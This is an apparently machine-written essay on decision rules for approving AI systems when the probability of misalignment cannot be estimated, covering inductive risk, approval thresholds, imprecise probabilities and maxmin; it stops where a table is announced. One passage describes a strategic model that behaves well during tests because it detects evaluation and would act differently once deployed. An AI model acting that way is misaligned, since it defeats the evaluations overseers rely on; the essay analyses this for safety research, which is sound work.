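# Approving AI systems when the probability of misalignment cannot be estimated

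## How the cost of error sets the evidence needed for approval

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim, or rejecting a true one, on incomplete evidence. Philosophers of science have used this idea to argue that the more harm an error would do, the more evidence a person should have before accepting the claim. They have mostly discussed drugs, chemicals and climate forecasts, but the argument applies just as directly to deciding whether to approve an advanced AI system, that is, whether to let others use it outside the laboratory. The people deciding must accept or reject the claim that the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intend and has no others that conflict with them.

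A company's safety board or a government regulator would like to settle that claim with a probability, but there is no agreed figure for misalignment. Nobody has a long record of comparable systems from which to count failures, some ways of failing may not have occurred to anyone, and a system might behave well in a test because it detects signs of being tested. This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which the probabilities, and perhaps even the list of possible outcomes, are unknown or disputed. The argument from inductive risk implies that a rational approver should ask for very strong evidence if a mistake would be catastrophic, but under deep uncertainty it is possible that nobody can currently produce evidence that strong.

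### Rudner's argument

The standard statement of the argument is Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). At the time, many philosophers granted that values affect which problems scientists study and that bias creeps into their work, but denied that values have any place in the scientific method itself. Philosophers now call this position the value-free ideal. Dressel's *Inductive risk* (2022) formulates it as the view that scientists should, as far as possible, avoid significant moral, political and other "non-epistemic" value judgments when they make genuinely scientific choices. The ideal permits epistemic values, such as a preference for theories that explain more. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces the modern debate to the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers hoped to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the time by allowing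 only reason and evidence to justify its findings.

Rudner thought the usual objections to the ideal were too weak, since they concerned scientists' human failings or their choice of topics. His own objection concerns method, and it goes like this:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So anyone who accepts a hypothesis has to judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
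4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

For step 4, Rudner compares two factory inspections. An inspector certifying that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require a high degree of confidence, while one certifying that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects can accept less. Rudner also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they had thought that probability high enough, and whether anyone had consciously framed the question this way. This example is much closer to AI than the buckles are, because there was no batch to sample from and no second attempt if the hypothesis turned out false.

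The argument applies to approval when the hypothesis is "this system is aligned enough to approve." Tests cover a small part of the situations that a system will meet after release, so they cannot completely verify this hypothesis. Anyone who approves the system has judged that the tests suffice, and that judgment ought to depend on what happens if it is wrong. Rudner's critics have mostly attacked step 1 by arguing that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, but an approving body cannot avoid the choice in this way. Dressel's version of the argument applies to choices that the evidence leaves open, that the chooser cannot avoid, and that affect things people care about outside science. Approval meets all three conditions. The choice is unavoidable because declining to decide leaves the system unreleased, which amounts to refusal for the time being.

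### The approval threshold

The argument so far only gives a direction: higher stakes, more evidence. A little decision theory turns it into a number. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, lists four values that bear on believing any claim, namely the value of believing it if it is true, the cost of believing it if it is false, the cost of not believing it if it is true, and the value of not believing it if it is false. For approval they pair off. Let B be how much better approving is than refusing if the system is aligned, and let L be how much worse approving is than refusing if it is misaligned. Refusal then counts as zero, and if p is the probability of misalignment,

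expected value of approving = (1 − p) × B − p × L.

Approving is better than refusing when this is above zero, which happens when

p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the highest probability of misalignment at which approving is still better than refusing. Equivalently, the odds of misalignment, p / (1 − p), must be below B / L.

Suppose that approving an AI system brings a benefit of 1 if it is aligned and a loss of 1,000 if it is not. The expected benefit of approval then exceeds the expected loss only if the probability of misalignment is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the benefit stays at 1, this threshold falls as the loss grows.

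| Loss if misaligned (L) | Approval threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Once the loss is large, making it ten times larger lowers the threshold to roughly a tenth of what it was. The threshold stays above zero as long as the loss is finite, so in principle some amount of evidence would always be enough to justify approval.

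Suppose also that the evidence only places p between 0.01% and 10%. Approving has an expected value of about +0.9 at the bottom of that range and about −99 at the top. The threshold of 0.1% lies inside the range, so the approver cannot decide from the range alone. Approval would be right for every p in the range if the loss were below 9, and refusal would be right if it were above 9,999. For losses between those two, the right decision depends on where in the range p lies, which nobody can determine.

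The formula assumes an approver who maximises expected value and can put benefits and losses on one scale. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, warn that treating different outcomes, such as human health and economic productivity, as numerically comparable requires simplifications that may be mistaken. The figures 1 and 1,000 are therefore an illustration, but the general relation between loss and threshold still holds.

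### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted most of Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He thought they should instead assign probabilities and leave the value judgments to whoever has to act.

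Jeffrey's reason is that many decisions can depend on the same hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will serve one of them badly. Always applying the strictest standard does not solve this, because it is wrong for every decision that calls for a less strict one. If the scientist instead reports a probability, the physician and the veterinarian can each compare it with a threshold that suits their decision.

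For AI, it is attractive to have evaluators estimate the probability of misalignment and others decide how much risk to accept. Suppose evaluators put the probability that a model is misaligned at 1%. A firm that wants the model to sort internal documents, and would lose 10 for every 1 it stands to gain, has a threshold of about 9% and can approve. An electricity company that would let the model control a grid unsupervised, with a possible loss of 1,000 for every 1 it stands to gain, has a threshold of about 0.1% and should refuse. A single "safe" or "unsafe" certificate would mislead one of them. This division of labour is also politically attractive because evaluators do not decide how much danger the public should bear.

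Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis than any other, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for the probabilistic view of science. The objection looks weak as a claim about belief, because a person can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a proposition about their own confidence. It is stronger as a claim about official reports. An evaluator may hold a degree of belief privately, but a published report has to state a particular figure, and others will act on it. Steele used this difference between private and public decisions to rebuild the objection in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012). Steele also generalised Rudner's assumption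 about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, so that the conclusion no longer depends on outright acceptance or rejection.

Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, framed it in terms of second-order uncertainty: a statement of uncertainty may itself be inaccurate, and someone has to decide that it is accurate enough. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, finds this unpersuasive because uncertainty about a probability can be averaged into a single probability. An evaluator who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10% should report about 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the evaluator has to know the weights. In the running example, giving the higher figure a weight of 1% puts the average just above the approval threshold, while a weight of 0.5% puts it below. An evaluator who cannot say what p is will hardly be able to tell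 which of those weights is right.

Most specialists have given up the value-free ideal, according to Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, but it still has some able defenders. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, renews Jeffrey's reply using theories of how to model rational belief. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that thresholds set by social values would weaken the justification of scientific conclusions. If the evidence does not settle a question, they reason, a moral preference cannot settle it either; it can only end the debate early, and it invites wishful thinking. They add that people disagree about values in ways that prevent rational consensus, so the approach needs a further standard for choosing among values, which it lacks.

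This worry is serious where AI developers test their own products, because a company that profits from release has a motive to find the probability of misalignment low. Douglas's answer, as Magnus describes it, is that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must never count as a reason to believe the claim. In the formula, B and L set the threshold and should not influence p. Uygun Tunç and Tunç do not think this distinction can be maintained inside science. But they also separate scientific judgments of evidence from practical decisions, and approval is a practical decision. The approver can therefore still use B / (B + L) as a rule, and their objection is a good reason to separate the people who estimate p from the people who stand to gain B. That separation works well as long as the first group can estimate p.

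### When there is no probability to report

Jeffrey knew that often no probability would be available. The most influential statisticians of the day held that in many cases no numerical probability could be justified, which is different from saying that every hypothesis is equally likely. Jeffrey's proposal depended on a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and he admitted that the lack of one might be fatal to it.

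The natural fix is to report a credal set, which contains every probability assignment consistent with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Every assignment in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. The probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest of that 2/3. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any assignment in the set gives it, which is 2/3 for blue. In the running example, the upper probability of misalignment is 10%, which means that the lowest probability of alignment is 90%.

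The rules of the game fix the ends of the range for the urn, but somebody has to choose them for an AI system. Three teams of evaluators could report different ranges from the same evidence, in a case where the threshold is 0.1%. The first leaves out a few pessimistic experts as outliers and reports 0.02% to 0.08%. The whole range is below the threshold, so the approver approves the system, which is a false acceptance if the pessimists were right. The second includes every expert and reports 0.01% to 10%. An approver who goes by the upper probability will refuse, and the public loses the benefit if the system was in fact aligned. The third distrusts the optimists instead and reports 1% to 10%, which makes refusal certain. The choice of range therefore makes one error or the other more likely, so evaluators face Rudner's question of how strong is strong enough when they decide which probabilities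 to leave out.

Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) offers the best answer to this. Betz agrees that a probability may be unavailable, but faults both sides for assuming that scientists can express uncertainty only as a probability. Scientists can also report ranges, bare possibilities, or conditional findings of the form "if one accepts these error rates, then this follows". If a statement is still open to doubt, they can weaken it until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic. At the extreme, they can admit complete ignorance. Betz's model is the guidance for authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and matches the form of each finding to the state of knowledge behind it. Stephen John's reply, *The example of the IPCC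 does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, disputes the model and argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

Betz is right that an evaluator can always hedge a claim until it is practically certain. "The probability of misalignment lies between 0% and 100%" carries no inductive risk, but it doesn't help an approver whose threshold is 0.1%. Hicks and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which greater reliability makes claims more qualified and less informative, and no formal method fixes the right balance. Elliott concludes that deciding when and how much to hedge is itself a value-laden decision. This seems correct for approval, because an uninformative report predictably favours refusal if the approver wants proof of safety and release if the approver wants proof of danger.

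Conditional estimates are more useful than a single wide range. Evaluators could report that p is at most 0.08% if one discounts the pessimists and may be as high as 10% if one does not, and the approver could then choose openly between them. Rudner would have accepted this, since he defined objectivity partly as being precise about the value judgments in an inquiry. But an investigation involves far too many such choices to pass them all to the decision-maker, a point Elliott takes from work by Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown. AI evaluators decide which behaviours to test, what to do with ambiguous results and when to stop, and each decision makes one of the two errors a little more likely. Many evaluators will also follow a convention, such as the 5% significance level, without weighing the two errors themselves. Magnus points out that the trade-off was then made by whoever established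 the convention, possibly long ago and with much smaller losses in mind.

### Imprecision, unknown failures and tests that a system can influence

A wide range would matter less if testing could shrink it or push it below the threshold. How far a test result moves a probability depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is misaligned divided by its probability if the system is aligned. Suppose aligned systems pass a certain test 99% of the time and misaligned ones 33% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so by Bayes' rule it divides the odds of misalignment by three. A probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, falls to odds of 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. For a credal set, each member is usually updated separately, so the range of 0.01% to 10% becomes roughly 0.003% to 3.6%.

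On these figures, five passes on tests with independent errors bring even the top of the range to odds of 1 to 2,187, lower than the 1 to 1,000 that the running example requires. If the loss were ten times as large, seven passes would be enough. High stakes alone therefore do not rule out approval. The difficulty is in the inputs to the calculation, where different kinds of problem need separate treatment.

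Imprecise probabilities are the mildest case. We know what could go wrong and how much evidence a passed test provides, but we have only a range for the starting probability of misalignment. The five passes lower the whole range if its upper limit starts below 100%. If the evidence leaves open every probability up to 100%, part of the range will stay above the threshold no matter how many tests the system passes.

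An unknown failure mode is one that nobody has described, so no test was designed to find it. The 33% figure doesn't apply to such a failure, because nobody can say how often a system with an undescribed flaw would pass. The flaw may also be missing from the original range, and its cost from L. A talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy conference, AAP (2026), made the related point that scientific advisers help choose which actions, states of the world and outcomes a decision-maker considers, as well as assigning probabilities to them. A range that covers only the failures someone thought to list can therefore be wrong even if it is narrow and honestly reported.

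The toxin in Rudner's factory cannot influence the chemist's test, but an AI system can influence the evidence used to judge it. A strategic model is an AI system that behaves well in tests because it expects this to serve aims it would pursue differently once deployed. If its evaluation awareness (its ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested) is good enough, it will pass 99% of the time, just as an aligned system does. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1, so the odds of misalignment stay at 1 to 9 however many tests the system passes. Polling more experts might narrow the range of starting estimates, and listing more failure modes might catch more accidents, but neither would change that ratio.

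## The view that a best-guess probability should decide

When a range of probabilities extends both above and below the approval threshold, an approver can pick one number from the range as a best-guess probability and apply the formula, even though the evidence does not determine that number. With a best guess of 1% in the running example, approving has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, so the approver should refuse unless tests lower the probability. People who favour this approach think that an approver has to act on some number, so it is better to choose one openly and stick to it. They need not believe that 1% is the true probability.

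### Why use a single number?

One argument is that every decision implies odds. In the running example, someone who maximises expected value and approves is treating the probability of misalignment as at most 0.1%, and one who refuses is treating it as at least 0.1%. An approver who says "I have no probability" still has to approve or refuse.

A refusal shows only that any implied probability is above 0.1%, which fits 0.2% as well as 10%, and it may not reflect a probability at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher James Joyce's reply that we cannot tell when behaviour reveals what people want without knowing more about their state of mind. Indifferent and undecided people also behave differently. Raising the benefit from 1 to 1.1 should lead an exactly indifferent approver to approve, but an approver who is undecided because p could be anywhere from 0.01% to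 10% will still be undecided.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a stronger argument, which looks at decisions in combination. Suppose that a person's probability of rain tomorrow is the whole interval from 10% to 80%. Someone describes two bets to them in advance and then offers the bets one after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
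- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not it rains. A person with a single probability of rain will take A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so they will always take at least one. For the person with the interval, each bet has a positive expected value on some probabilities and a negative one on others. If that makes each bet optional, they may turn down both and miss out on a certain $5. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational for someone who cares only about money and whose opinion about rain stays the same.

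The same thing can happen with approvals. Suppose an insurer offers a contract that costs 0.5 and pays 1,001 if the AI system is misaligned, even if no one approves it. Approving the system and buying the contract gains 0.5 whether or not the system is misaligned. But an approver with a range of 0.01% to 10% could refuse approval because p might be 10%, and then refuse the contract because p might be 0.01%. An approver with a single best guess would not refuse both, because refusing approval requires a p of at least 0.1%, and the contract is worth buying at any p above 0.05%.

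Elga considers several ways of keeping the interval without letting someone refuse both bets. They could bet according to its midpoint, 45%, but then a ticket paying $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to them, which is odd if the evidence is too vague to fix a probability. Refusing A could instead narrow the interval to between 60% and 80%, which would make B compulsory. But by the same reasoning, choosing a rain poncho over a suede jacket would make someone confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Finally, refusing A could commit the person to taking B, or we could call the two refusals irrational as a pair. Elga objects that someone who has refused A and now faces B has the same money at stake as someone who was only ever offered B, so the same choices must be rational for both.

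People still dispute this last step. In a July 2026 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, one commenter argued that a person who knows B is coming has four options (A, B, both or neither) and can rule out "neither". Elga's objection applies here too, since once A is no longer on offer, nothing the person cares about obliges them to take B. But the objection looks weaker for a regulator, which can publish a policy and has reasons to keep to it that a bettor who cares only about money lacks.

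Elga has also withdrawn part of the argument. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that it does not rule out one rule for deciding with probability intervals, which is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value. Sahlin and Weirich defend this rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. A person who follows it and foresees their own later choices will take both bets, although the rule, oddly, sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also point out that an argument like Elga's would show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong.

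So Elga's argument does not prove that a rational approver needs a single number. It also has limited practical force where the losses are largest, because no insurer could pay for a catastrophe, so the certain gain would not be available. It does show that an approver can't just report a range and treat each decision as a free choice. A regulator that uses the top of the range when asked to approve a system, and the bottom when asked to fund safeguards, will make decisions that no single estimate could justify together.

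Dorr (2023), in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, raises a more basic doubt about what an imprecise credence (a degree of belief with no single value) is. Definitions differ so much that Dorr doubts their proponents are all describing the same thing. Representing the belief as a set of probabilities makes this harder, since many sets have the same limits. One set might contain only 0.01% and 10%, and another those two values and everything in between. Even if we knew what it was like to have those limits, we might not know how having one set differed from having the other. By contrast, a best guess of 1% has a fairly clear meaning in terms of the odds on which a person will act. Dorr's doubt is less of a problem for official reports, because a published range need not describe anyone's state of mind if it only lists the estimates that the evaluators could not rule out.

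### Kaivanto's model of AI approval

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) shows how to combine a prior probability with test results when deciding whether to allow an AI innovation. This model comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Kaivanto argues that mild forms of the two principles are compatible, since both require a regulator to consider how bad each possible error would be.

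A regulator can err by blocking a harmless system (a false positive) or by allowing a harmful one (a false negative). The loss from each error is how much worse the outcome is than if the regulator had made the right decision about the same system. In the running example, blocking an aligned system loses a benefit of 1, and allowing a misaligned one causes a loss of 1,000. Kaivanto wants these figures to cover everything, including any new risks the intervention creates. If better tests are on the way, the loss from wrongly allowing a system should also include the lost chance to decide later with better evidence.

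Suppose that a test gives each system a score, and that higher scores suggest misalignment. The regulator blocks every system that scores above some cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more misaligned systems but also blocks more aligned ones. The expected cost of error is lowest if the likelihood ratio at the cutoff equals

(probability of alignment / probability of misalignment) × (cost of wrongly blocking / cost of wrongly allowing).

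The regulator should approve only if the likelihood ratio of the result is below the critical likelihood ratio. At a best guess of 1%, the critical ratio is 99 × 1/1,000, or 0.099, so a misaligned system must be at least about ten times less likely to pass than an aligned one. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since multiplying the prior odds of misalignment, 1 to 99, by 0.099 gives 1 to 1,000, the approval threshold in odds form.

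How often a system can meet this demand depends on the test. Kaivanto measures the quality of the test by the discriminability index,

d′ = (θ₁ − θ₀) / σ,

where θ₁ is the average score of harmful systems, θ₀ is the average score of harmless ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which the model takes to be bell-shaped and equally spread in both groups. At a d′ of 1, a randomly chosen misaligned system scores higher than a randomly chosen aligned one 76% of the time. At a d′ of 2, this rises to 92%. Putting the running example and a best guess of 1% into Kaivanto's formulas gives these approval rates:

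| d′ | Aligned systems approved | Misaligned systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0006% | 0.00005% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.5% |

With the weakest test, the best cutoff is so strict that practically no system passes, so there is no point in waiting for the score. Kaivanto calls this a red light. A green light means the best cutoff is so lenient that practically every system passes. In the amber zone between them, the score can change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. Because costs are finite, the cutoff is never infinitely strict or lenient, and the regulator has to choose how unlikely a surprising score must be before it can be ignored. With the tolerance used in one of Kaivanto's illustrations, the running example gets a red light at any d′ below about 0.76 and an amber light above that. If the best guess were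 0.01% instead of 1%, the test with a d′ of 0.5 would give a green light.

If d′ is zero, aligned and misaligned systems have the same distribution of scores. Every score then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the decision depends only on the ratio of expected losses. At a best guess of 1%, wrongly blocking has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and wrongly allowing has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the light is red. At any best guess below 0.1% the light is green, and there is no longer an amber zone. Kaivanto uses this case to explain polarisation. People who don't trust the science treat d′ as zero, so those who fear lost innovation call for no restrictions and those who fear harm call for a ban. No study will change either group's position.

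Kaivanto mentions that researchers who are not independent may game the research process, which would increase σ and lower d′, but leaves a full treatment to future work. Kaivanto does not analyse strategic models, which would lower d′ in a different way, by giving misaligned systems the same average score as aligned ones.

The model also needs inputs that may not exist. Kaivanto doubts that anyone can determine how bad each kind of error would be for general-purpose AI models, because their possible uses are open-ended, and expects interest groups to contest every parameter. The prior probability is at least as big a problem. Users of signal detection theory normally estimate it by counting how common the harmful condition is in a sample. For advanced AI systems, they have to use a best guess instead, and Kaivanto notes that the cutoff is unusually sensitive to the prior.

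### How the choice of number changes the demand

The table below shows how much the evidence required in the running example depends on the best guess. The third column gives how many times more likely an aligned system must be to pass testing than a misaligned one. The last column gives the number of passes required if each pass divides the odds of misalignment by three, as in the earlier example, and the tests' errors are independent.

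| Best guess | Expected value of approving untested | Factor required | Passes required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.9 | none | 0 |
| 0.32% | −2.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | −9 | 10 | 3 |
| 5% | −49 | 53 | 4 |
| 10% | −99 | 111 | 5 |

Two of these best guesses are midpoints of the range. The arithmetic midpoint of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, which requires a factor of about 53. The geometric midpoint, which is as many times larger than the bottom of the range as it is smaller than the top, is 0.32% and requires a factor of about 3. So two evaluators who both choose a midpoint could disagree by a factor of nearly 17 about how strong the evidence must be.

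Evaluators cannot use decision theory to choose between these figures, but they can use it to reject one defence of the lower one. Suppose an evaluator picks 0.32% because they think each order of magnitude in the range is equally likely. Expected value depends on the average probability, which is about 1.4% for that distribution because the high values contribute most of it. The required factor would then be about 15. An evaluator who wants to use 0.32% needs some other reason, such as a belief that the higher estimates are less credible.

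An approver also can't safely apply a midpoint formula to one range at a time. If the probability of misalignment is between 0.01% and 10%, the probability of alignment is between 90% and 99.99%. The geometric midpoints of these ranges add up to about 95%, but they should add up to 100% because the system must be either aligned or misaligned. Elga credits Sarah Moss with the related correction that a person who bets by arithmetic midpoints can bet in ways that match no single set of precise probabilities. A best guess therefore has to be a coherent set of probabilities, which the approver can't get from the evidence that produced the range.

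### Is the number arbitrary?

Critics of this approach object that a best guess is made up. If the evidence only places p between 0.01% and 10%, someone who says 1% has added something that is not in the evidence. Elga, who goes on to argue against this objection, illustrates it with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to say that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is 54%, or 91%, or 18%, and a faster computer would not help. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that people who give every hypothesis a precise probability fail to give their evidence its due.

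Most approvers could estimate the probability of misalignment if pressed, but their estimate wouldn't necessarily be a good guide. Nobody can yet check past estimates of misalignment in advanced AI against results, as election forecasters can with their predictions. Evaluators might consistently guess too high or too low and have no track record from which to find out.

Defenders of best guesses reply that a regulator that refuses to name a single number still makes a choice, but hides it. If it publishes a range of 0.01% to 10% and then refuses approval, it has acted on the upper part of the range, and the developer can't tell why. If it publishes 1%, the developer can ask why it did not choose 0.05%. They add that a range is no less arbitrary, since it requires choosing two numbers instead of one.

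That last point is only partly right. Changing the range to between 0.02% and 8% would not affect whether it contains the threshold, while moving a best guess from 0.08% to 0.12% would reverse the decision. A range is therefore less sensitive to arbitrary choices, as long as the approver uses it only to describe the evidence. If the approver decides by the range's upper end, the arbitrary choice of that end matters again, because lowering it from 10% to 5% roughly halves the evidence required.

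Dorr accepts that any exact number can seem arbitrary but argues that imprecision can be worse, because it can keep people from learning from evidence that an arbitrary number would let them use. In Dorr's example, a lamp lights whenever a spinner stops at a white point, and the white points are so irregularly scattered that standard mathematics assigns them no total length. No exact probability that the lamp will light seems justified, so one might use the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person gets this spinner or an ordinary one that is one-third white, and the lamp then lights on 10 of 30 spins. Dorr thinks the person should obviously become more confident that they have the ordinary spinner. But if the strange spinner's chance of producing that exact sequence could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest probability that they have the ordinary one falls from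 1/2 to almost zero.

The reply is right that stating a number gives critics of a public decision something to attack. But the evidence may still not support the number, and readers may mistake "1%" in an official report for a measurement. A regulator can make this mistake less likely by publishing the full range next to its best guess, along with the evidence that each value in the range would require.

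### Out-of-reach thresholds and approval without tests

Even with a best guess, it may be impossible to meet the approval threshold. Suppose all the available tests share a blind spot, and a misaligned system is a third as likely as an aligned one to pass them all. Passing would lower a best guess of 1% to about 0.34%, which is still above the threshold of 0.1%. More tests with the same blind spot wouldn't lower it further. If the loss were 1,000,000, a system with a best guess of 1% would need test results about 10,000 times as likely from an aligned system as from a misaligned one. Whether anyone can produce evidence that strong depends on the tests that exist.

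A low best guess has the opposite effect. If the best guess is 0.05%, approving the untested system in the running example has an expected value of about +0.5, so the approver could release it without any tests. An inexpensive test would still be worthwhile. With the earlier example's pass rates of 99% and 33%, approving only after a pass raises the expected value to about 0.82. But an approver who would lose more than about 0.3 by waiting for the result should skip the test.

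If d′ is zero, the test is useless whatever the approver's best guess. An approver with a best guess of 0.05% should then release the system untested, and one with a best guess of 1% should refuse it, even though both have the same evidence. Elga's argument does not show which of them is right. It concludes that a rational person's probabilities must be sharp, but leaves open whether more than one sharp probability can be rational on the same evidence.

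## The view that the worst plausible probability should decide

Some decision theorists and defenders of precaution think approvers should not rely on a best guess about the probability of misalignment, because the evidence cannot show which guess is right. If the evidence leaves open a probability as high as 10% and the loss would be permanent, they think the approver should decide as if the probability were 10%, and the developer should have to rule that figure out.

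One reason for this view is that a best guess does not show how much evidence supports it. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes two patients, each with a best-guess probability of 2/3 of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The first patient's tests all agree, while the second patient's contradict each other. Expected value calculated from the best guesses favours the same treatment for both, but a doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second.

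Another reason is that an approver who wrongly refuses an aligned system can usually approve it later (although refusal has a worst case of its own), but one who approves a system that causes a permanent catastrophe cannot undo the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators often disregarded the danger because nobody had proved a link with lung disease, and by the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Placing the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a motive to build good tests, whereas a company that may sell a product until someone proves it dangerous has a motive not to look for dangers.

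### The maxmin rule

The usual formal version of this view is the maxmin rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from a set of axioms in 1989. For each option, the approver works out the expected value under every probability in the credal set and notes the lowest. The approver then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest:

value of an option = minimum, over all p in the credal set, of its expected value under p.

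In the running example, refusing is worth 0, and the value of approving falls from about +0.9 to about −99 as p rises from the lower to the upper probability. The minimum value of approving is therefore below 0, so the approver refuses. With only these two options, the maxmin rule amounts to comparing the upper probability with the approval threshold B / (B + L).

The rule follows mainly from two of the axioms. The first, uncertainty aversion, means that if someone likes two options equally, they like a mixture of the two at least as much. In the urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, a $100 bet on blue has a lowest expected value of $0, because there may be no blue marbles, and so does a bet on yellow. But someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two colours to bet on has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the proportion is, so the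 mixture has an expected value of about $33. The second, certainty-independence, means that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome, in the same proportion, never changes which of them a person prefers.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences satisfy their axioms choose as if they were taking the minimum expected utility over some set of probabilities. The theorem derives this set from a person's preferences, so it doesn't show that the set must match the range evaluators report. Someone whose set contains only 0.05% satisfies every axiom and would approve the system. The axioms support the view that 10% should decide only if we add the premise that an approver's set should include every probability the evidence leaves open.

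*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for adding a premise like this. One is ambiguity aversion, which means that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. If evaluators somehow established that p was exactly 0.05%, an approver who was only averse to ambiguity would approve, but a risk-avoidant approver who gave the bad outcome three times its normal weight would still refuse. The case for using the upper probability depends on ambiguity, so it should weaken once the range is narrow.

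*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses a similar test. It defines a gamble as marginally desirable if its worst-case expected gain across a credal set is not negative, and compares this to checking a financial position against a set of plausible stress-test scenarios.

### Other rules for the same range

Minimax regret is an alternative to the maxmin rule for choosing with a credal set. It selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. Approving has a maximum regret of 99, reached if p is 10%, and refusing has a maximum regret of 0.9, reached if p is 0.01%, so this rule also favours refusal.

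Maxmin and minimax regret can differ on what caution requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maxmin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours treatment, because treating the lake brings a regret of at most 5, while doing nothing brings a regret of 7 if the treatment would have worked. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a rule for precaution because it takes some account of lost benefits, while Hansson prefers maxmin because precaution is about avoiding the worst case.

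*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies worst regret to a related problem. A developer has to choose a fixed rule for dividing computing power between research, safety work and customers before knowing how productive the safety work will be.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of an option's best and worst expected values. If w is the weight on the worst, approving is better than refusing when

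(1 − w) × 0.9 − w × 99.1 > 0,

which requires w to be below about 0.9%. An approver would have to ignore the bad end almost completely.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. Approving is best if p is 0.05% and refusing is best if p is 5%, so the approver may do either. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Bradley discusses this rule and an even more permissive one from Peter Walley, and argues that under severe uncertainty rationality may only be able to rule some options out.

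The table applies these rules to the original range and to two narrower ones, with the same benefit of 1 and loss of 1,000.

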